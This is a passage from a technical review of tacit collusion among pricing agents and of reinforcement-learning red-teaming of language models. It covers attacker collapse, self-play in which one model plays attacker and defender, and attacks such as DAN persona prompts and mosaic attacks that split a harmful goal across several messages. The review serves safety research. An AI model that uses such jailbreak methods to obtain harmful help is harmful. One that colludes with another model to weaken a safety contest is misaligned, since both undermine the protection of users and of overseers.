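Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, address both speed and symmetry. They trained 1,000 Q-learning agents in advance and sorted them by how well they colluded with their training partners and how well they resisted exploitation. Each firm then chose which type of agent to use and how fast it should keep learning. The agents played unfamiliar opponents for 10,000 rounds, which is about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

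When the firms had equal costs, their choices had equilibria in which the agents achieved 50–70% of the possible gain from collusion. Collusion can therefore emerge without a million rounds of joint training and without the firms choosing the same settings. Shorter contests and starting values that made cooperation look less rewarding both reduced collusion.

Unequal costs were a bigger obstacle. When one firm's costs were 20% lower, that firm did best with agents that priced competitively, and collusion no longer lasted. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of 76% with a much larger difference in costs, but both of their firms used the same algorithm and settings. So high prices between unequal firms may depend on both firms keeping an algorithm even though one of them would do better with a different one.

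Luo and colleagues found no credible threats between the trained pairs, meaning punishments that the punisher would benefit from carrying out. Some of their Q-learning agents still did well against an opponent playing its best reply, because that reply was to cooperate. An agent's reactions can therefore discourage undercutting without being credible threats in this strict sense.

Language-model pricing agents can reach similar outcomes. In tests by Luo and colleagues with equal costs, the choice between language-model strategies also had at least one equilibrium with collusive prices. Agents that had colluded more before the contest tended to keep colluding, or to return to high prices even after an opponent exploited them. This behaviour looks more like forgiveness than punishment, but it reveals little about its cause. The proof of lock-in concerns tables with untried cells, so it doesn't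 apply directly to a language model.

### Proposed remedies

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, assume that punishment sustains high prices and try to remove it. Their method, CURB, changes what each agent learns from:

adjusted reward = profit − λ · D

D measures how much the agent's pricing after its rival undercuts differs from its pricing after its rival cooperates. It is 0 if the agent behaves the same way in both cases and 1 if the prices it chooses in one case never overlap with those it chooses in the other. λ sets the size of the penalty. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that a large enough penalty eliminates equilibria that depend on punishment. However, both agents could still settle on the monopoly price and charge it regardless of what the other does, so CURB also gives them invented experiences in which they undercut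 a rival and suffer no retaliation.

Without CURB, two Q-learning agents achieved 88% of the possible gain from collusion. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the invented experiences alone left it almost unchanged. With both, the figure fell to 0.3% at λ = 0.2.

This pattern suggests that neither explanation is complete. The penalty should have been enough on its own if punishment were the only cause of the high prices, and so should the invented experiences if the agents had never learned that undercutting is profitable. Real retaliation may have outweighed those experiences until the penalty suppressed it, although Sivachandran and Paleja might also have seen a larger effect if they had added more invented experiences.

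Other remedies don't depend on finding punishment. An online marketplace can show cheaper sellers more prominently. When Sivachandran and Paleja trained agents under two versions of this rule and then removed the rule, collusion was only 4–7% of its maximum. Changing an agent's partner also disrupts coordination, but only until the agents relearn it. A regulator with access to the Q-tables could check the two lock-in conditions directly by comparing recorded values. Chica and colleagues warn that a regulator who looks only for retaliation could miss high prices that are sustained without it.

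### High prices without punishment

Some agents keep prices high although they cannot punish a rival. In a study by Hansen, Misra and Pai, bandit algorithms, which estimate the profit from each price and cannot retaliate, set prices above the competitive level. Eschenbaum and colleagues let Q-learning agents remember only their own last price, so that they could not see a rival's price cut, and found that collusion then survived when the agents changed partners.

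Other agents could punish a rival for undercutting them but don't learn to. Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method that developers use to fine-tune language models. It reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods, ten times faster than soft actor-critic. The agents charged high prices whatever their rival did, so either could have profited by undercutting the other. Retaliation may well help keep prices high in some Q-learning pairs, but high prices can last without it. An attacker and a defender could likewise settle into a pattern that benefits both without either learning to punish the other.

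## Red-teaming models that stop searching against a fixed target

The pricing agents all adapted to a rival that was also learning, so it is hard to tell how much of their behaviour came from the interaction. Training an attacker against a frozen target, a language model whose weights never change, removes the second learner. Attackers trained this way often end up repeating a few attacks, so part of the problem arises even when the defender doesn't learn.

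Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, set out the basic method, in which the attacker's reward depends on how a classifier scores the target's answer. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and the attacker was also based on Gopher. It wrote questions that could open a conversation, and the classifier estimated the probability r that the chatbot's reply was offensive. The reward was:

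reward = −log(1 − r)

This is about 0.1 when r is 10%, 0.7 when r is 50% and 4.6 when r is 99%. An output without a question mark scored −3.

Before the reinforcement learning, Perez and colleagues fine-tuned the attacker on questions that had already drawn offensive replies. To stop it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring question, they added a KL penalty for moving away from this starting point:

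total loss = α · KL penalty + (1 − α) · reinforcement-learning loss

They trained attackers with three values of α. In the table, Self-BLEU measures how much each question's wording overlaps with that of the others, so a higher score means more repetition.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher with a simple prompt | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
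| Gopher fine-tuned on successful questions | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.40 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.30 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

At α = 0.40, the attacker was about as successful and as varied as the human adversaries. Lowering α to 0.35 doubled its success but cut the share of distinct sequences by almost half. At 0.30, 78% of the questions contained the same word.

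In the two-by-two example, a KL penalty deterred the attacker from hard attacks. Here it also kept the attacks varied, so a developer who lowers the penalty gets stronger attacks but fewer kinds of them. Perez and colleagues considered varied attackers useful for coverage and narrow ones useful for imitating a determined adversary. They also suggested training the attacker and target jointly, which they thought might greatly increase the target's robustness.

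### Rewards for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, gave two reasons for the loss of variety. Reinforcement learning strengthens the first few attacks that work until the attacker produces little else, and nothing in the reward encourages it to look for new ones. Raising the KL penalty restored some variety but made the attacks much less effective. They added further terms to the objective:

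R(y) − β · KL − λ · log π(x) + λ₁ · B₁(x) + λ₂ · B₂(x)

R(y) scores how unwanted the target's answer y is, and π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt x. The entropy bonus, −λ · log π(x), rewards less predictable prompts. B₁ and B₂ are novelty rewards that fall as x becomes more similar to prompts the attacker wrote earlier in training, so a repeated attack gets less reward each time, even if it still works. B₁ compares wording, while B₂ compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

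Hong and colleagues trained small GPT-2 attackers to add a few words to film reviews so that another GPT-2 model would continue them with toxic text. Rewarding the attacker for new prompts made the attacks much more varied without making them less effective. Against models that follow instructions, it improved both variety and effectiveness. Rewarding varied replies from the target worked less well, because familiar prompts can also produce them.

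These results cover every prompt written during training, so an attacker that moved from one narrow pattern to the next could score well on this measure while being repetitive at any given moment. That matters little to a developer collecting weaknesses, but a defender in co-training learns from the attacker's current attacks.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) splits the problem into two steps. First, a language model generates many different goals, each with its own test of success, such as whether the target's answer urges daily exercise. The attacker then learns to achieve whichever goal it receives, with an additional reward for staying close to an example attack written for that goal. This produced variety by the usual measures, but the attacker still often relied on a small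 set of tactics. Beutel and colleagues therefore had it make several attempts in a row, showed it its past attempts, and rewarded successful attacks that differed from them in style or tactics. They report considerably more varied attacks than earlier general methods, at a high success rate.

Other work found that novelty rewards often fail to keep attacks varied. *Active Attacks* (2025) reports that attackers trained with a novelty reward still converged on prompts from a single hazard category, although they collapsed less severely than attackers trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method. The paper's own method, which changes the environment during training, found attacks in 6 of 11 categories. In *Red Teaming Game*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained attackers and defenders in turn and included a measure of variety in meaning, but variety still fell somewhat as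 training went on.

Part of the difficulty is choosing how to measure the diversity of attacks. According to *CoFiBreak* (2026), distances between embeddings depend heavily on what an attack asks for, so two attacks that use the same trick can look different because their goals differ. *CoFiBreak* instead rewards new strategies and, within a strategy, new content that doesn't depend on the goal. It found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful fine-grained strategies as the strongest baseline. But its list of strategies is fixed, so it can't add a new kind of attack during training.

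Instead of training the attacker to maximise reward, *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) trains it to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. When choosing between two attacks with rewards of 0.4 and 0.3, an attacker that maximises reward should always choose the first, while a proportional one chooses it 57% of the time. This removes the incentive to concentrate on the best attack, but the attacker still has to discover the others. *Active Attacks* found that earlier attackers of this type also converged on a single category.

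### Three forms of attacker collapse

An attacker can lose variety, strength or validity, and these losses look different in the training record.

An attacker that has lost variety still succeeds, but with fewer kinds of attack. Its success rate may even rise, as it did for Perez and colleagues, so a developer has to measure variety separately. A defender trained on its attacks gets many examples of one weakness and few of any other.

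A weakened attacker produces attacks that fail even though the target still has weaknesses. Rewards for variety can contribute to this. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) added a reward for attacks that differed from a set of reference attacks. In one setting, the success rate fell slightly on familiar goals and rose on unfamiliar ones. But with the settings that had worked best without this reward, training collapsed to extremely low success rates, and the paper could not explain why. The reward for success was only 0.2 with those settings, so the attacker might have gained more from being different than from succeeding, but the paper did not test this.

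An attacker that has lost validity scores well with outputs that aren't real attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* guards against this by giving an attack prompt a score of zero when its formatting suggests that the attacker has answered the harmful request itself. Perez and colleagues penalized a missing question mark as a simple validity check. A judge that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones can cause the same problem even when the prompt is well formed.

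The losses can also occur together. When *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) removed a reward for variety within each batch, its attackers converged on a very narrow range of prompts. Some repeated the same few words, and the target repeated them back. These prompts scored well for toxicity or untruthfulness but gave little information about how the target would fail in ordinary use.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested separately for training failure and loss of variety. Tava stopped a run if more than 20% of attacks were invalid in three successive training attempts, if six successive attempts produced too little signal for an update, or if success had once been high and then stayed very low at four successive checkpoints. A run crossed the variety threshold if its attacks became at least a quarter less varied than the untrained attacker's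 while still succeeding. All three runs crossed the variety threshold, and none triggered a stopping rule.

### How the learning signal disappears

Many recent projects train attackers with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attack with other attempts at the same goal. The attacker writes a group of G attacks, and attack i earns reward rᵢ. Its advantage determines whether training makes the attack more or less likely, and how strongly:

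Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + η)

μ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation, which measures the spread. η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and k of the G attacks succeed. The mean is then k/G and the spread is √[(k/G)(1 − k/G)], which gives:

advantage of a success = √[(G − k) / k]

advantage of a failure = −√[k / (G − k)]

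With one success in eight attempts, the successful attack gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. With four successes, the values are 1 and −1. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the reward.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸ and all eight succeed with probability p⁸.

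| Success rate | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Groups with a learning signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | about 0% | 8% |
| 5% | 66% | about 0% | 34% |
| 30% | 6% | about 0% | 94% |
| 95% | about 0% | 66% | 34% |
| 99% | about 0% | 92% | 8% |

A weak attacker learns little because it rarely succeeds. At a 1% success rate, it would need 69 attempts at a goal for an even chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker that nearly always succeeds also gets little signal, so training does little to make it search for other weaknesses.

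Pollack and Blair's backgammon networks also learned fastest when both players had roughly even chances.

Tava's runs, which used groups of 16, allow a rough check of the calculation. The median success rate in training rose from 4.2% over the first three updates to 40.1% over the last three, and the share of groups with a learning signal rose from 39% to 89%. If every goal were equally difficult, the formula would predict shares of about 50% and almost 100%. The observed shares are lower, as expected when some goals are much harder than others, because attempts at the same goal then more often all fail or all succeed.

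Larger groups help, but they require more attempts. Graded rewards also help because they distinguish between failures, so the attacker can improve before any attack succeeds. Suppose seven attacks meet a complete refusal and score 0, while the eighth gets a partly useful answer and scores 0.1. The eighth attack has an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had fully succeeded, because dividing by the spread of the rewards cancels the size of the difference.

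That cancellation also amplifies mistakes. If the judge accidentally gave one of eight identical refusals 0.01 and the rest 0, that attack would get the same advantage of 2.65. Graded scores also don't help when the judge gives every refusal 0. *Learning to Attack and Defend* therefore scores the attack prompt as well as the defender's answer. This gives the attacker a signal when successes are rare, but it also rewards the attacker for something other than making the defender fail.

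A graded reward doesn't keep attacks varied either. Perez and colleagues used one, and their attacker still converged on one pattern. Their method did not compare attacks within a group, so dividing by the spread cannot be the only cause of narrowing.

### The same attacker with frozen and learning defenders

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one attacker against a frozen defender and another against a defender that was also learning, to find out where the narrowing of attacks starts. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 goals and was rewarded only for success. Tava measured variety as the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal, divided by the distance for the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means the attacker has kept all its original variety.

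| Attacker updates | Frozen defender | Learning defender |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 24 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The attacks lost about half their variety even though the defender never changed. A learning defender seems to have delayed the loss without preventing it. The delay is uncertain because Tava ran each condition only once, and the two runs already differed by 0.16 after two updates, before the learning defender had trained. Liu and colleagues also report more varied attacks when attacker and defender learn together.

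From the first iteration on, successful attacks were less varied than attacks overall, and nothing in the reward offset this. In the last four iterations against the frozen defender, 80% to 92% of valid attacks began with the same four words. Late in training, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 60% of the time, and the others succeeded 47% of the time. GRPO compares attacks only within a group, so an approach that works almost half the time can still become less likely because another works slightly better. In several late iterations, attacks without the common opening had negative advantages on average.

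Tava did not directly measure whether these advantages changed the probability of particular attacks, and the advantages are not the only possible cause. Attacks also grew longer during training, which accounts for a small part of the measured loss against the frozen defender. The overlap in three-word sequences hardly changed, so a measure based on wording alone would have missed most of the narrowing.

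### What collapse lacks to become collusion

Collapse against a frozen target is not tacit collusion, because the target earns no reward and so gains nothing when the attacker stops searching. An attacker that has lost variety also often succeeds, which makes the target appear weak, whereas when two learning models tacitly collude, few attacks succeed and the defender appears strong.

The attacker's situation resembles lock-in, in which pricing agents stopped trying other prices and so never learned what those prices would earn. A comfortable equilibrium would also require a defender that trains on the narrowed attacks and learns to stop them. That would lower the attacker's reward, which should push it towards other attacks. Whether it finds any that work depends on how often it still tries other kinds.

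Suppose the defender has cut the success rate of the pattern the attacker uses most to 1%, while other kinds of attack would still succeed half the time. The attacker makes eight attempts at each goal.

| Attempts using other kinds | Overall success | Groups in which all eight fail | Successes from other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9% | 61% | 85% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 89% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 92% | 5% |

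In the first case, more than a third of the groups still have a learning signal and most successes come from the other kinds of attack, so training should move the attacker towards them. In the last case, few groups have a signal, and it mostly reinforces the pattern the defender already handles. The defender encounters hardly any successful attacks of other kinds, so it gets almost no training on them. An outsider who used attacks of those kinds would succeed half the time.

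Some training rules would stop this slow progress completely. In Tava's earlier runs, the attacker skipped an update unless at least 64 attacks belonged to groups with a signal, and the defender trained only if at least four successful attacks were available. At a success rate of 0.1%, the attacker would produce about three successes in a round of two attacker updates, normally too few for an attacker update and often too few for a defender update. Skipping attacker updates would also remove the KL penalty's pull towards the attacker's original, more varied behaviour, which might otherwise restart the search.

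Tava's experiment with a learning defender did not reach this state. The defender did train on increasingly similar attacks, with the share that used a hypothetical scenario rising from 16% to 56% over the first six rounds. It learned to prefer the safe answer in nearly all its training examples, but between 57% and 65% of new attacks still succeeded at the end. The attacker was therefore under little pressure to change, while the defender kept receiving corrections. Each defender update took only about 12 small steps, so longer training might have let it stop the narrowed attacks.

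Even if both models had stopped changing, this would have been tacit collusion only if the attacker scored higher at that point than under full competition. That could happen, for example, if harder attacks carried a larger KL penalty. An attacker that has merely forgotten how to produce harder attacks is not colluding, because it would score higher if it found them again.

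## One language model playing both attacker and defender

Training an attacker against a defender that keeps learning takes the least memory when one language model plays both roles. In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues' system, a single set of weights generates both the attacks and the responses, so every update changes both players. But training that makes the model better at refusing harmful requests may also make it worse at writing them.

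### A round of Self-RedTeam

Each round starts with a plain request from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests. As the attacker, the model rewrites the request. A harmful request should become less obviously harmful but keep its purpose, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless. As the defender, the model receives only the rewritten request and answers it. Half of the 26,000 training requests are harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the rest go to the defender unchanged.

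In both roles, the model writes private reasoning before its public text. The training program passes on only the public text, so the defender never receives the attacker's reasoning. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter classifier called WildGuard, also evaluates only the public text. It gives yes-or-no labels for whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

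Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Training on the game's rewards alone damaged ordinary conversation. On an instruction-following test, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate against GPT-4o fell from 37% to 21%. When they mixed in 30,000 examples of the original model's answers, the rate was 38%. They treat the version with these examples as the full Self-RedTeam method.

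### Which rewards add to zero

The table lists every term in the two players' payoffs. The letters h, q, f and v stand for fixed amounts.

| What the training program scores | Attacker | Defender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answer | −h | +h | 0 |
| Harmful answer | +h | −h | 0 |
| Refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one | −q | +q | 0 |
| Answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one | +q | −q | 0 |
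| Following the format for reasoning and public text | +f or −f | +f or −f | −2f, 0 or +2f |
| Rewriting a request without changing its harmful or harmless label | +v or −v | none | +v or −v |
| KL penalty | −β · KL_att | −β · KL_def | zero or below |

The training game is not zero-sum because only the rewards for harmfulness and refusal cancel. Once the model always follows the format and the attacker always preserves the label, the format and label terms add a constant 2f + v to the players' combined reward, so the players can't jointly gain any more from them. The KL penalty then remains the only source of joint gain.

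The reward for preserving the label also discourages better disguises, because the judge decides whether a rewritten request is still harmful. If the attacker gets a harmful answer with a request that the judge recognises as harmful, it earns h + q + v. If it disguises the request so well that the judge labels it harmless, the same answer earns only h − q − v, because the defender now gets credit for answering a harmless request. The better disguise therefore lowers the attacker's reward by 2q + 2v. This works like the penalty on hard attacks in the two-by-two example, since an outsider loses nothing by fooling the classifier.

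Dropping the reward term would create another problem, because the attacker could stray further from its assigned goals and the defender might no longer see a balanced mix of harmful and harmless requests. Even with the reward in place, the share of rewritten requests that kept their label fell to roughly 60% when Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender.

### What the safety theorem leaves open

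Liu and colleagues proved that a defender at Nash equilibrium gives only answers the judge scores as safe. Their theorem covers an idealised version of this game, in which a harmful answer scores −1 for the defender, a refusal scores 0, and any other safe answer scores 0 or more.

The proof treats the defender's reply to a prompt as one fixed answer, but language models usually pick among possible answers at random. Suppose the defender answers a certain prompt safely and helpfully 60% of the time, scoring 1, and harmfully 40% of the time, scoring −1. The average score is 0.2, so an attacker does better with prompts the defender refuses, which score 0. If the attacker never sends the risky prompt, the defender's answers to it don't affect either payoff, and the pair can be at equilibrium. An outsider who sends it still gets a harmful answer 40% of the time. For a defender that picks its answers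 at random, the theorem therefore guarantees only that the average score on each prompt is not negative.

Liu and colleagues also apply the theorem to a constrained game, in which the defender must not refuse harmless requests. They write that the guarantee carries over unchanged, but the proof needs a small repair, because it assumes the defender can switch to refusing everything, which the constraint forbids. Switching to refusing only harmful requests would serve the same purpose, provided the model can learn such a policy.

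In the idealised game, a useless defender can satisfy the theorem. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, show this with an attacker that sends only requests for which no answer scores above 0:

1. A defender that refuses everything scores 0, and no other defender can score more against these requests.
2. The attacker cannot push the score below 0, because every request it could send meets a refusal.
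3. Neither player gains by changing alone, so the pair is at a Nash equilibrium.

A defender that refuses harmful requests and helps with all others also scores 0 against this attacker, so the game's scores don't distinguish the two, even though one is useless to anyone with a harmless question. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that reaching an equilibrium doesn't ensure a model is useful.

The rewards that Liu and colleagues used make this outcome less likely. A defender that refuses everything earns h + q on harmful requests but h − q on harmless ones. With equal numbers of each, it averages h, while a defender that distinguishes them perfectly earns h + q every time. Refusing everything is therefore not the defender's best response to the attacker as long as training still includes harmless requests and the judge labels them correctly. An attacker could bring the problem back by making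 harmless requests look harmful to the judge, but it would then lose v on each one.

Self-play can still make the model refuse more often. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 98% of harmless requests written to look harmful. After self-play without private reasoning, it answered 53% of them, although it still answered 98% of plainly worded safe requests in another test. It had apparently learned to refuse requests that resembled attacks. It answered 85% of the harmful-looking requests when trained with private reasoning, and 94% when trained with both the reasoning and the added examples. The Qwen models changed less, and still answered 89–95% of these requests without the reasoning.

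### Self-play compared with training one role

To see what co-training adds, Liu and colleagues trained some models only as attackers, against a fixed defender, and others only as defenders. Training against the fixed defender led to the kind of collapse described in the previous section. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics, 86% of the attacker-only model's attacks used the same one. No tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacks, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6 with self-play, compared with 1.9 for the attacker-only model.

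Self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of the methods compared, so a learning defender was not enough to keep attacks varied. Writing out a plan first may help the attacker find different ways to rewrite a request, whether or not the defender adapts.

The results for defenders depend on the test. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded when both training methods included the added examples. The WildJailbreak test uses disguised harmful requests, and DAN is a set of jailbreak prompts that ask a model to take on a persona without restrictions.

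| Model | WildJailbreak: original | Defender-only | Self-play | DAN: original | Defender-only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 51.7% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 39.0% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 54.0% | 23.0% | 23.9% |

Self-play did better on WildJailbreak at every size but had no advantage on DAN. Liu and colleagues score DAN and three other sets of harmful requests with fixed labels instead of a guard model like the one used in training. On these four sets, self-play beat defender-only training in 6 of 16 comparisons across the four models in the table. Without the added examples, it did better in 14 of 16. So self-play can teach a defence that carries over to other tests, but much of its advantage disappeared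 when Liu and colleagues also preserved conversational quality.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of an adapting attacker. Self-play generated new prompts, which increased the number of training samples by 50%. The defender-only model appears to have trained on WildJailbreak's plain requests, whereas the self-play model also trained on disguised ones. Training the defender alone on an equally large, fixed set of disguised attacks would be a stricter baseline.

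During self-play, the defender's rate of harmless answers levelled off near 100%. Outside attackers did much better against the finished models. PAIR, which repeatedly revises a single prompt, succeeded 11–19% of the time against the three Qwen models. AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by selection and mutation, succeeded 11–45% of the time. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several messages, succeeded 62–80% of the time, down from 76–88% before training.

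A comfortable equilibrium would produce these gaps, but they have other possible explanations. X-Teaming attacks through conversations, while the training game used only single messages. PAIR and AutoDAN can try many prompts before one succeeds, while the attacker in training had one attempt. Liu and colleagues also stopped training after 200 of 300 scheduled steps, so the models may still have been changing.

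### The shared-weight argument

La Malfa and colleagues argue that using one model as both attacker and defender weakens the contest between them. They warn of "implicit coordination or collusion between roles", in which the model becomes consistent with itself instead of searching for its own weaknesses.

Their argument starts from the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises an objective fastest. Let J_A be the attacker's average score, J_D the defender's, θ the shared weights and η the size of an update. If an update follows the defender's gradient, the attacker's score changes approximately as follows:

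J_A(after) ≈ J_A(before) + η · ⟨∇J_A, ∇J_D⟩

The term in angle brackets is the inner product of the two gradients. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the two roles can't develop independently.

Under these definitions, however, J_A is exactly −J_D. Both are averages over the same attacks and answers, generated by the same weights, so their gradients are always exact opposites and the inner product is −‖∇J_D‖². This shows only that one player's gain is the other's loss. Adding the two gradients would give zero, so the model would never learn anything.

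Actual training avoids this because it uses only the attacker's text to update the attacker's role and only the defender's text to update the defender's. With r for the defender's score, the two update directions are:

g_A = average of −r · ∇ log π(attack)

g_D = average of r · ∇ log π(answer given the attack)

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to the text. The full gradient of the attacker's score is g_A − g_D, since the score depends on both texts. An update of η · g_D therefore changes the attacker's score by:

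η · ⟨g_A, g_D⟩ − η · ‖g_D‖²

The attacker would lose η · ‖g_D‖² even with separate weights, because the defence has improved. The effect of sharing weights is η · ⟨g_A, g_D⟩. The argument therefore holds in a corrected form, but the algebra doesn't determine the sign of this term. Sharing weakens the attacker if the two directions conflict, strengthens it if they agree and, to this approximation, makes no difference if they are at right angles.

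Suppose both directions have length 1 and a cosine of −0.3, so their inner product is also −0.3. A defender update then lowers the attacker's score by 1.3η instead of η, and an attacker update lowers the defender's score by the same amount. If both updates are applied together with the same step size, the extra losses cancel in the score between the two roles. But each role improves by only 0.7η against a fixed opponent, compared with η if the weights were separate. This damage would not appear in the training score, but tests against outside opponents could detect it.

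With separate weights, the rewards stop changing the weights only when g_A and g_D are both zero. With shared weights, this also happens when g_A and g_D are equal in size and opposite in direction, even if each role could still improve on its own. That would be a comfortable equilibrium without tacit collusion, since neither role gains from it. Exact opposition is unlikely in a model with billions of weights, but partial opposition would slow learning in both roles.

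Liu and colleagues adjust the scores separately for each role, and found this important for training one model on opposing rewards. Dividing a role's scores by their spread changes the length of its update, which can stop one role from dominating, but it can't remove a conflict between the roles because the update's direction stays the same.

La Malfa and colleagues also point out that when the defender resists an attack, the update makes the safe answer more likely and the failed attack less likely, so the model learns to avoid attacks that it already handles. But any attacker trained by reinforcement learning, even one that doesn't share weights with the defender, learns to drop failed attacks, and this should also lead it to look for better ones. When an attack succeeds, the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful answer less likely. A large model might learn both, because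 it receives different instructions in each role.

### Separate adapters on a frozen model

La Malfa and colleagues propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which keeps the original model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each role. The adapters modify the model's calculations and add about 1–3% to its parameters. Updating one adapter leaves the other unchanged. They adapted Liu and colleagues' code and kept the same judge and reward scheme.

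They then tested the attackers on 100 harmful requests. GPT-5.4 judged the results and counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave substantive harmful help. They also tested the attackers in cross-play, where each one faced the other method's defender.

| Attacker | Defender | Success at 3B | Success at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapter | Original model | 35% | 24% |
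| Shared weights | Trained with separate adapters | 6% | 6% |
| Separate adapter | Trained with shared weights | 17% | 18% |

The adapters produced stronger attackers. Each test used 100 requests, and gaps of 17 and 15 percentage points against the same original model are larger than the choice of requests would usually produce by chance.

La Malfa and colleagues also conclude from the cross-play results that the shared-weight defender is much more permissive. Part of that difference arises because it faced stronger attackers. At 3B, the shared-weight defender cut the adapter attacker's success from 35% to 17%, about half, while the adapter defender cut the shared-weight attacker's success by two thirds. At 7B, the shared-weight defender cut success by a quarter and the adapter defender by a third. The adapter defenders still did better, but by less than the raw success rates suggest.

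Standard safety tests show a different pattern for larger models. The table gives the success rate of disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and how many of the seven tests that used harmful requests each method did better on.

| Model size | Original model | Shared weights | Separate adapters | Tests won by shared weights | Tests won by adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% | 0 | 7 |
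| 7B | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 3 | 3 (one tie) |
| 14B | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% | 5 | 2 |

At 14B, the shared model defended better than the adapter version on most tests. Plainly worded harmful requests from WildGuard's test set succeeded 2.2% of the time against the adapter version, slightly more than the 1.7% against the original model. Larger models may have enough capacity to keep the two roles apart, so conflicts matter less. Small adapters may also limit how much a large model can learn. These results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

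Self-RedTeam also performed worse in these tests than Liu and colleagues had reported, so the critique compares its adapters with a weaker version of Self-RedTeam than the one in the original results. For the 3B model on WildJailbreak, Liu and colleagues measured a fall from 86.6% to 53.9%, compared with 94.9% to 88.5% here. For the 14B model, they measured a fall from 74.2% to 37.2%. The two groups may have used different checkpoints or test settings.

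Separate adapters stop the roles from sharing trained weights, but they also keep the original model frozen and restrict training to a small number of new parameters, which could by itself preserve the skill of writing attacks. On a set of reasoning and mathematics tests, the 3B model's average accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.1% with shared-weight training, but only to 73.8% with adapters. Some of the attacker's weakness might therefore come from a general loss of ability. Training a single adapter in both roles, or fully training two separate models as in MAGIC and AdvGame, would help isolate the effect of sharing.

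The adapter attacker also wrote longer attacks, averaging 233 tokens at 3B and 251 at 7B, compared with 59 and 90 for the shared-weight attacker. La Malfa and colleagues attribute the adapter attackers' success mainly to this greater length and a more varied vocabulary. The attacks' average similarity in meaning was about the same for both methods, so the extra success doesn't show that separate weights led the attacker to a wider range of ideas.

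Separate adapters don't prevent attacker collapse either. In some runs, training quickly became unstable and the model produced nonsense, typically one repeated punctuation mark. Even in usable 3B runs, the attacks sometimes included leftover remarks about rewriting a prompt. La Malfa and colleagues report that larger models need careful tuning to avoid such failures.

### Measured gradients and attacks over several messages

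*Reflections and Fragments*, an October 2026 follow-up by La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, including two of the Self-RedTeam researchers, reports that the two roles' gradients conflict when a single model learns both. With separate adapters, the inner product of the two updates is always zero because they change different parameters. But when the researchers converted the adapters' updates into the changes they would make to the underlying model, the conflict reappeared.

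This supports the corrected form of the shared-weight argument. The two roles require conflicting changes to the same weights, and separate adapters prevent either role from overwriting the other. The evidence doesn't establish how much the conflict reduces robustness. A shared model could resolve a conflict later in training, and the better results of shared weights at 14B suggest that the reduction may sometimes be small. *Reflections and Fragments* also notes that separate adapters still influence each other through the attacks and answers they produce, and that separation alone doesn't guarantee convergence, safety or robustness.

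The follow-up examines mosaic attacks, which split a harmful goal into several requests that each look harmless. Self-RedTeam's reward for preserving the harmful label would discourage such requests, because a judge that sees them one at a time should label them harmless. The new judge instead reads the whole conversation.

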